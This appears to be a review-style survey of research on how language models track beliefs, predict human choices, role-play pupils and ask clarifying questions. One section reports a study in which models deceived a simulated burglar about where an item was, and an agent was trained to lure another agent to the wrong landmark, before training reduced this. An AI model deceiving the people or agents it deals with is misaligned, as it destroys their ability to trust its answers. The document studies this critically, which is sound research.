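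If Bob can't see what Carla does, the correct answer to what he believes is in her cup is "unknown". If a sentence in the story says he can observe her, the answer is "coffee". The researchers copied activations from a story with that sentence into one where Bob can't observe Carla. Copying at the sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and copying at the question changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when they copied at both places. This pattern fits another lookback, because replacing only one of two matching marks leaves a pair that no longer matches. It is less clear what information this lookback retrieves, since stories with two characters leave several possibilities open.

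In these stories, Bob knows nothing about Carla's cup, so he has no false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in BigToM stories, which do include false beliefs, and in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters. However, they used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly, 80 for each test, so the results describe how it succeeds and give little direct evidence about its mistakes.

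### One store and a switch

When a character in a text has a false belief, a language model must track both what the character believes and what is true. In an example from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. A model could store "blue" with a label that marks it as Anna's belief, or it could store both colours in the same general format and select one when it is asked a question. Steele, Wen and Han found evidence for the second arrangement in three families of open models.

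Researchers searched for a small part of a model's activations that controls its answer when they copy that part from another text. A part they found using questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 89 to 95 per cent of its original effect. In one model, a part found using questions about reality kept 85 per cent of its effect on answers about belief. The same part of the activations therefore holds a colour whether the colour is real or only believed.

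The researchers found the switch between real and believed colour at the last token of the question. Without intervention, the models usually complete "the cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers copied part of the activations from a separate text in which somebody believes that a different object is, say, green. This changed the answer to "blue", the believed colour of the cup, and never to "green", so the copied part made the model answer from the belief but did not carry a colour. A different part switched the answer from the believed colour to the real one. Both parts worked in every case, and neither had more than 28 per cent of its effect when the researchers used it in place of the other.

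Such experiments can create combinations of numbers that never occur in normal use. To check that the models also use the switch in normal use, the researchers removed it from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96 to 0 per cent on questions about belief and from 100 to 2 per cent on questions about reality. Removing a random part of the same size hardly changed accuracy.

The study also shows how a probe can mislead. In one model, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. The part of the activations that controls the colour at that word works equally well for both, and the model chooses between them later, at the question. The probe's accuracy alone could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model picks its answer using this label.

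A text can state a belief directly or leave the model to infer it. For example, if Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, the model should infer that she thinks it is blue. Changing which painter she saw changed the models' answers in about 99 per cent of cases. The models kept stated and inferred beliefs in largely the same store, so it appears that a belief can enter that store through the lookback or from a direct statement.

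All three 3-billion-parameter models in the study failed this task, and all three 7-billion-parameter models passed. Only one family, Qwen, had a model at both sizes, so this doesn't establish a sharp threshold. The smallest Qwen model did well after four worked examples, so it had some of the ability but didn't use it without examples. It still couldn't distinguish a belief from a conflicting fact when the text stated both. Among Trott and colleagues' 41 models, performance improved more gradually with size.

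### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

A photograph, like a belief, can be out of date. If somebody photographs a food truck on one street and the truck then moves to another, the photograph still shows the first street. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik compared how preschool children reason about such "false" photographs and about false beliefs. A photograph has no mind, so if a language model uses the same mechanism for both, that mechanism is not specific to minds.

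*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) made this comparison in Qwen2.5-14B and added a third kind of task, from Python. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old contents when the program changes `a`, just as Sally keeps her old belief when she misses the move. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too, as Sally's belief does when she watches the move.

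They copied the output of one attention head at a time between matched texts and measured

*s* = *m*(after copying) − *m*(before copying)

where *m* is the model's score for the answer that the copying should produce, minus its score for the original answer. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Raising the difference by 1 multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7.

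Two largely separate groups of heads stood out. The output of one, mainly in layers 29 to 35, depends on whether the belief has diverged from the world, regardless of the answer. The other, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. When the researchers changed both the answer and whether the belief had diverged, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate tests, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. Gemma-2-27B gave a similar result.

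Mostly the same heads responded to outdated photographs and copied lists. To test whether these heads also used the same signal across tasks, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of them. For each task, they measured the difference in a head's average output between outdated and up-to-date cases, then added a change in that direction while the model did another task. The table gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of directions taken from the task the model was doing.

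| Directions taken from | Questions about beliefs | Questions about photographs | Questions about Python lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 (20.9 logits) | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 (23.2 logits) | 100 | 39 |
| Python lists | 75 (15.6 logits) | 23 | 100 |

Directions taken from photographs changed answers about beliefs at least as much as directions taken from beliefs did. Transfer from beliefs to photographs was weaker, and transfer to and from Python was much weaker in most cases, so the three tasks share a signal inside the model but are not identical there.

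In the stories, the outdated answer was always the first place mentioned, so the signal might have reflected only that position. The Python tasks let the researchers vary position separately. The heads' outputs correlated far more strongly with whether the list was a copy (0.85) than with the position of the item in question (at most 0.21).

The signal also affects where the second group of heads retrieves information from. When a character had a false belief, these heads attended more to the object's old location than to its current one. Subtracting the signal reversed this.

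### Whether this amounts to theory of mind

Simple recitation is an unlikely explanation for these results, because there is no reason a model that had only memorised retellings of the Sally–Anne story would use the same heads for Python lists. But nothing Sahin and colleagues found is specific to minds. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence of brain machinery specialised for thinking about minds, though some later work questions it.

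A general mechanism can still contribute to theory of mind. Someone who uses ordinary memory to track where Sally was is still tracking her belief. But unlike photographs, beliefs guide what people do to reach their goals, and can be about other people's beliefs. The experiments don't test whether the model connects an outdated record with what the person who holds it will want or do next. Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks share, so they don't rule out additional parts that serve only beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the companion to the paper on Anna's cup, also points towards a general mechanism, because it finds the same store and switch when a text describes a fiction, another time or something that might have happened.

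If the mechanism is shared, a model could also learn skills it needs for false beliefs from texts other than stories about mistaken people. Training on program code, descriptions of old photographs and novels may also reward a model for keeping an old value separate from a new one, so the number of stories about mistaken people may matter less. ToMnet seems to have benefited in a similar way, since its targets' limited view gave it relevant practice even without false beliefs. Nobody has tested this explanation in language models by removing some of these texts from training, and Sahin and colleagues don't know at what stage of training the heads acquire their role.

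The three accounts of the mechanism may overlap. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal determines whether a lookback retrieves the old or the current value. The switch found by Steele and colleagues has a slightly different role, because it depends on whether the question is about belief or reality, while the divergence signal depends on whether the story has left the belief out of date. All three teams studied some version of Qwen2.5-14B, so researchers could test directly how these parts fit together.

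### Where an egocentric error could arise

If a model gives an object's real location when asked where Sally thinks it is, the error could have arisen at several points. The model may not have represented that she missed the move. It may have represented this too weakly to affect the answer, which would fit the fragile probe results for characters' beliefs. Or it may have had both the real location and Sally's believed location available, and retrieved the real one.

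Questions about nested beliefs provide some evidence for the last possibility. Steele and colleagues told models that Ben thinks a cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, then asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The original Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 9 per cent of the time and usually gave the real colour instead. The version trained to follow instructions scored 94 per cent. But the original version scored almost 100 per cent when the prompt told it to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it. It had what it needed to answer but didn't combine the steps unless prompted.

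The switch may also help explain why models that can report a belief often fail to act on it. A question about what Anna thinks contains a cue to answer from her belief, but a request for help usually doesn't. Without that cue, the models tend to complete a sentence with the real value. This is normally right, since a sentence that begins "the cup is" is about the cup. It becomes an egocentric error only when the task depends on somebody's belief without mentioning it. This hypothesis is untested, because nobody has yet compared how the switch works in questions and in actions.

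Turning off one signal doesn't reliably produce the error. When Sahin and colleagues subtracted the divergence signal at a late layer, the retrieving heads attended more to the object's current location, but only 5 per cent of answers about false beliefs changed to that location. Information about the character's belief must also reach the answer by other routes.

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models released in 2023 and 2024, most with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Outsiders can't examine the activations of the strongest commercial models. The test texts are short and uniform. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates and one Python template, and Steele and colleagues used a few sentence patterns and a small set of colours. The models usually had to answer in a word or two, whereas current systems often write long reasoning first and may keep track of beliefs in that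 text. Models could also use other mechanisms to track beliefs in longer stories, in which a character learns several things in turn or hears a false report.

### Making a model represent itself and others alike

The experiments so far look for the difference between a model's record of the facts and its record of somebody else's view. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce a related difference, between how a model represents itself and how it represents others. They reasoned that a model must treat someone differently from itself to deceive them, so making the two representations more alike might make the model more honest.

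They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. Training reduces

*D* = average of (*a*(self) − *a*(other))²

where *a*(self) and *a*(other) are the activations at one layer for the two prompts.

In the test, the model and Bob, a burglar, want the same valuable item. Only the model knows which of two rooms holds the item, and Bob asks where to look. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception. The last column of the table is for a separate test, Perspectives, on which all three models scored 100 per cent before training.

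| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Perspectives score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. After the training, the two larger models also completely stopped deceiving Bob in a treasure hunt, but Mistral-7B still deceived him in nearly every case.

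The models may not have become more honest, because the honest answer in the burglar test is also the egocentric one. A model recommending a room to itself would name the one with the valuable item, so training that makes Bob's case resemble its own encourages the same answer for him. After training, Mistral-7B gave Bob the honest answer, directing him to the room with an expensive coffee machine. It explained that the plastic fork in the other room was "a decoy to mislead others", which makes little sense as a reason for being honest.

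An experiment with reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent, which doesn't know, follows it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. They then trained it to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was in sight, while keeping its movements close to what they had been. Afterwards it behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But a blue agent that takes less notice of whether the red one is following will be worse at luring it, whatever else the training changes.

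The Perspectives test was meant to show that the models could still tell Bob's view from their own. The model finds an object in one room, Bob finds the same kind of object in another and mentions it, and a game-show host asks where Bob thinks the object is. A model that couldn't separate Bob's view from its own at all would name its own room, so the high scores rule that out. But Bob's belief is true, and the model has read that he saw the object in his room, so it can answer by repeating that.

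The models could therefore still take another's perspective in a case that didn't require them to set the facts aside. Carauleanu and colleagues didn't test false beliefs, where treating others like oneself would do the most damage. Testing the models on stories like the one about Noor, with one version where she sees the swap and one where she doesn't, would show whether the training also made them more likely to assume that others share their knowledge.

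## How language models predict and respond to real people

Researchers can compare a model's predictions about real people with what those people did, whereas story characters like Noor and Anna do whatever the researchers who invented them decided. A model that tracks every character's beliefs in a story could still be wrong about people in general, for example about how carefully they calculate. Testing it on invented stories won't reveal the error if their author makes the same mistake.

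### Predicting which gamble people choose

Suppose someone can choose between a certain $45 and a 50 per cent chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so someone who only wanted to maximise average winnings would take it, but many people prefer the certain $45. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) took 9,831 problems of this kind from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people, and asked five models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose.

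The models reasoned step by step to predict people's choices. The table shows how strongly their predictions correlated with the actual choices and with the rule "take the option with the higher expected value". A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
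| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to the rule than Llama 3 70B's, but no closer to people's choices. GPT-4o's predictions still correlated slightly better with people's choices than the rule did (0.61 against 0.48), so its occasional departures from the rule must have brought it closer to what people chose.

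Part of the mismatch could come from the form of the question. When 70 per cent of people take a gamble, a model asked to predict one participant's choice will be right most often by always answering "the gamble", even if it expects a 70–30 split. But Liu and colleagues also asked the models what share of participants would choose each option, and the results were similar.

The models chose in much the same way when asked to decide for themselves, and GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule. This pattern is consistent with an egocentric error, but there are other explanations. Liu and colleagues point out that writers and editors remove many mistakes from books and articles, so a model trained on such text may overestimate how well people reason. Another is that step-by-step reasoning turns the problem into arithmetic. When GPT-4 Turbo answered without it, the correlation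 with the rule fell to 0.41, and in some cases the probabilities seemed to have no effect on its answers.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen. The model could therefore predict less rational behaviour, but didn't do so when asked about people.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Someone who takes one sweet instead of two others probably likes it more than someone who takes it instead of one other. Taking one electric shock instead of two is much weaker evidence of a preference. People in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

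Like the observers in the food-truck experiments, people make these inferences as if others chose almost perfectly. GPT-4o therefore interprets people much as they interpret each other, although it predicts their gambles badly. Someone who judges by intuition whether a model understands human decisions may approve of the assumption that makes its predictions wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same gambles, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. They cite a 2006 study in which people also expected others to be less swayed by risk than they actually were.

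### Expecting others to think further ahead

In a guessing game that economists often use, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If they all work that out and choose 33, the best choice is 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 15 and eventually to 0. A player who chose 0 when the group's average was 30 would probably lose to somebody near 20, so winning depends on how far the others will reason. In a well-known experiment from 1995, nobody chose 0 and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10.

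With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's choice. If the numbers are *a* and *b*, two-thirds of their average is (*a* + *b*)/3. This is below the midpoint between them, (*a* + *b*)/2, so the lower number always wins and 0 can't lose. Yet in an earlier study, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models descriptions of opponent groups like those in the original experiments and had the models play against them. The models adapted to the type of opponent in the expected direction, but played as if their opponents would reason further ahead than human players had assumed. They also failed to identify the winning strategy in the two-player game.

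A low number may come from textbook discussions of the game, which give 0 as the answer, so it doesn't prove that a model expects clever opponents. Models also don't always overestimate people. Alekseenko and colleagues cite another game, about requesting money, in which models reasoned less far ahead than people did. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* by Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also found differences between human and model reasoning in games, and recommends more research before anyone uses models to simulate people in them.

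People make a similar assumption about machines. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), more people chose 0 against language models than against other people. Most of those who explained this choice said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0.

### Assuming that others would choose the same

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for the false consensus effect in language models. They gave four models the stories that Ross and his co-authors used with students in 1977. In one, a class votes on whether to write papers individually or in groups. Each model played 40 invented students and estimated how many people would agree with its choice.

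When Claude 3 Opus was told that it had chosen individual papers, it estimated that 60 per cent of people would want them. The estimate was 40 per cent when it was told that it had chosen group papers. GPT-4's estimate was about 60 per cent in both cases. Each model showed a reliable effect in three of the four stories.

Claude's 20-point difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since Dawes's formula gives a difference of 33 points when one's own choice is the only evidence. The researchers assigned the models' choices because the models kept picking the same option, so the experiment also shows little about whether models project their own preferences. GPT-4, for example, chose individual papers for all 40 students. A model that uses one typical answer for everybody will misjudge how much people disagree, even if it gets the majority right.

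Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments originally designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Developers who used such a model's own answers to predict investors might therefore predict their preferences reasonably well in tasks like these, but predict less well how they judge evidence.

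### Predicting people without modelling their beliefs

Training a language model to predict what people choose, rather than what they write, can bring its predictions closer to human behaviour. Liu and colleagues mention that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz had earlier trained a language model on the same set of gambles, and that it then matched people's choices about as well as programs built for that purpose. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to human results from many psychological experiments.

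Critics question whether Centaur explains anything about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that two systems can produce the same choices by entirely different processes. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, and adds that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that has nothing to do with people. Both objections bear on whether Centaur represents what people believe, but neither makes its predictions less useful.

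Suppose a woman goes to the same café every Tuesday. One model has learned her habit, and another represents her belief that the café is open. Both predict that she will go next Tuesday, even if the café has closed without her knowing. Once she reads about the closure, the second model predicts that she will stay away, while the first still predicts a visit unless its training data included similar cases. Records of real behaviour seldom show what each person had read. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes more generally that such records contain no labels for beliefs or desires, so researchers can't tell whether a model has inferred a belief or learned something correlated with it.

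Invented scenes can include those labels. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, created 448 scenes in text, pictures or video, each with six possible next actions for one character. Their program, MENTIS, has a language model describe the physical scene and everyone's mental state, then work out what the character can observe. The model simulates the result of each action, and the program picks the action with the best score for being possible, fitting the character's mind and being socially appropriate. The scores below are averages for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

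| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Sees only the six options, not the scene | 31.3 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons step by step | 74.6 |
| MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical scene | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

Without mental states, the program scored 12 points lower, hardly better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But "mental states" here included wishes, feelings and social norms, so the drop doesn't measure the value of beliefs alone. The researchers also chose which action was "right" for the character. People scored 98.5, so they nearly always agreed with that choice, whereas people often disagree about which gamble to take. A program that does well on these scenes has learned what a character should sensibly do next, but the assumption that people act sensibly may be what fails with gambles.

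### Users who say something false

A language model's user may be mistaken about something the model has information on. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief, as described in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In one kind of question, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o and later models were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and often corrected the user instead.

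When the statement was about someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", the drop was only 1.6 per cent. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, reports that the newer models were right about 95 per cent of third-person false beliefs and 62.6 per cent of first-person ones. A model that couldn't represent a false belief should have failed with Mary too, so the difference must come from something about being addressed by the person who holds the belief.

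In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) think that the models answer whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. They gave ten open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, and varied how the user expressed the belief. They then added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade checking the facts. The table gives the percentage of false statements for which the models correctly confirmed what the user had said.

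| The user says | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Forbidding the models to check facts helped in every row of the table. Their written reasoning also fits this explanation. On false statements, the models were right 25.1 per cent of the time when they checked the facts and 75.8 per cent of the time when they didn't.

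Models usually failed more often to confirm a user's attitude when the statement was false, but when users said "I seriously doubt", models failed more often when it was *true*. Doubting a true statement is also a mistake, so in both cases the models had most trouble confirming an attitude that the facts didn't support. Users' certainty made this worse. The five largest models were right at least 73 per cent of the time when users said they were up to 80 per cent confident, but the models' accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points when users said they were 100 per cent confident.

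The right answer in this test is always yes, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in another experiment, where they reduced a model's attention to the statement while it answered. Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed 71 per cent of false beliefs, up from 59, while its accuracy at judging the same false statements fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The other nine models improved little or not at all. Nguyen and Salim suggest that future work mix in questions such as "Do I *not* believe that X?", which would give a similar check on the instruction.

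Correcting the user may also be the more helpful response. People rarely ask a program what they themselves believe, and a user who says "I believe this medicine is safe with alcohol. Do I?" probably wants to know about the medicine. In expert reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the management researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré accepts that correction is useful but thinks a model should acknowledge the belief first. A psychiatrist's assistant, for example, has to record what a patient believes even if it is false. Nguyen and Salim's multiple-choice format can't credit a reply that both acknowledges the belief and corrects it, such as "Yes, you said so, but it isn't true."

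### Representing a pupil's mistake

A tutor has to represent a pupil's mistake without making it. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger works out 52 − 38 as 26 instead of 14. One who borrows from the tens but forgets to reduce them gets 24. Both get 58 − 32 right, because it needs no borrowing. To find out what a pupil believes, a tutor must therefore choose problems where the misconception changes the answer, just as a psychologist testing for an understanding of false beliefs needs a story in which Sally is mistaken.

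*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model that a developer might want. A simulated student should have one misconception and otherwise reason correctly. A tutoring model should represent many misconceptions and still solve every problem correctly when asked to.

In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generate examples of pupils' misconceptions to train language models, and keep those that pass a consistency check. If a model infers a misconception from a wrong answer, applying that misconception to the problem should produce the same wrong answer. After training on these examples, models got better both at inferring misconceptions from pupils' answers and at giving the answers that a misconception would produce.

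Without special training, a language model playing a pupil often shows knowledge that the pupil shouldn't have. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and misunderstood. In a subtraction exercise, 66.9 per cent of the departures from the profile involved knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had, compared with 55.4 per cent in a science exercise and 36.5 per cent in an addition exercise. In a further 8 to 12 per cent of departures, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned from the teacher, although its instructions were to do neither. These cases may still be realistic, since a real pupil might well learn something from a good teacher.

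The researchers used only conversations with at least one such departure, so these figures don't measure how often simulated pupils fail. The direction of the errors resembles the curse of knowledge in role-play.

Xu and colleagues then replayed the teacher's last remark to five model configurations, with and without the preceding conversation. GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had played these pupils, broke the subtraction profile in 61.7 per cent of cases when it saw only the remark, and in 70 to 90 per cent when it also saw the conversation. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the cases, because this model had already failed in those conversations. But most of the other configurations showed a similar pattern. More capable models usually broke the profile less often, but giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it slightly worse when it had the conversation.

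*StudentSim* (2026) describes a common explanation for why language models struggle to play a pupil who understands only part of a subject. According to this "competence paradox", the model's habits of reasoning well and being helpful override the instruction. If so, a model that plays the role badly may still have represented the pupil's misconception. *StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same learner. This is a stricter test than asking whether a simulated pupil sounds like a child, but it still measures answers rather than the misunderstanding behind them.

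### Checking what the other person means

People in conversation can ask each other questions instead of inferring everything. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three ways of checking or signalling shared understanding: asking what somebody meant, asking for more information, and acknowledging what they said. They took 300 real conversations about emotional support, English lessons and charitable giving. Each time the supporter, teacher or fundraiser was about to speak, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. On average, GPT-3.5 did these three things 77.5 per cent less often than people did.

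The table shows the percentage of messages of each kind in the emotional-support conversations.

| Writer | Asks for more information | Acknowledges | Asks what was meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on example conversations | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| The same model after preference training | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
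| GPT-3.5, told to do all three | 42.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to how Shaikh and colleagues defined them. They counted a message only if it did nothing but acknowledge, so a reply that began "I can understand why" and then gave advice didn't count. The shortage of questions is harder to explain this way.

Preference training, which steers a model towards the replies that raters prefer, made Mistral 7B ask for more information less often, but acknowledge and clarify more often. What became worse in all three cases was the timing. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

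κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *a* is how often the model and the person agreed on whether to do one of these things at a given point, and *e* is how often they would agree by chance. For acknowledgements, κ fell from 0.27 to 0.19. Two people reach an average of about 0.37. In a second group of models, trained on ratings from real people, preference training reduced both the frequency and the timing scores.

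The preference data are a likely reason. In the set used for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones.

Scoring one reply at a time can discourage questions even when users would benefit from them. Suppose a user asks for "the usual report", and the model's best guess about which report this means has a 0.6 chance of being right. The right report is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing is then worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. But a rater who sees only the next reply may give the question 0.3 because it doesn't contain a report. Training will then favour guessing, which scores 0.6 on average. If the rater doesn't know which report the user meant either, a wrong guess may look as good as a right one.

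A model might also fail to ask because it doesn't recognise that the request is unclear, and researchers can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to ask using conversation records alone. If reluctance were the whole problem, telling GPT-3.5 to ask should have produced questions in the right places. With that instruction, it asked for more information far more often than people did, and the timing of these questions matched people's more closely than before (κ rose from 0.12 to 0.26). But the timing of its questions about what somebody meant matched people's slightly less well than chance. GPT-3.5 seems to have lacked some of the judgement about when to ask, though all these models date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones may do better.

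Shaikh and colleagues suggest rewarding models for how well a whole conversation goes. Developers would need either a great many conversations with people or a model to play the user. A simulated user that understands too much, like the simulated pupils, might make sense of a reply that would confuse a real person, and training would then not discourage such replies.
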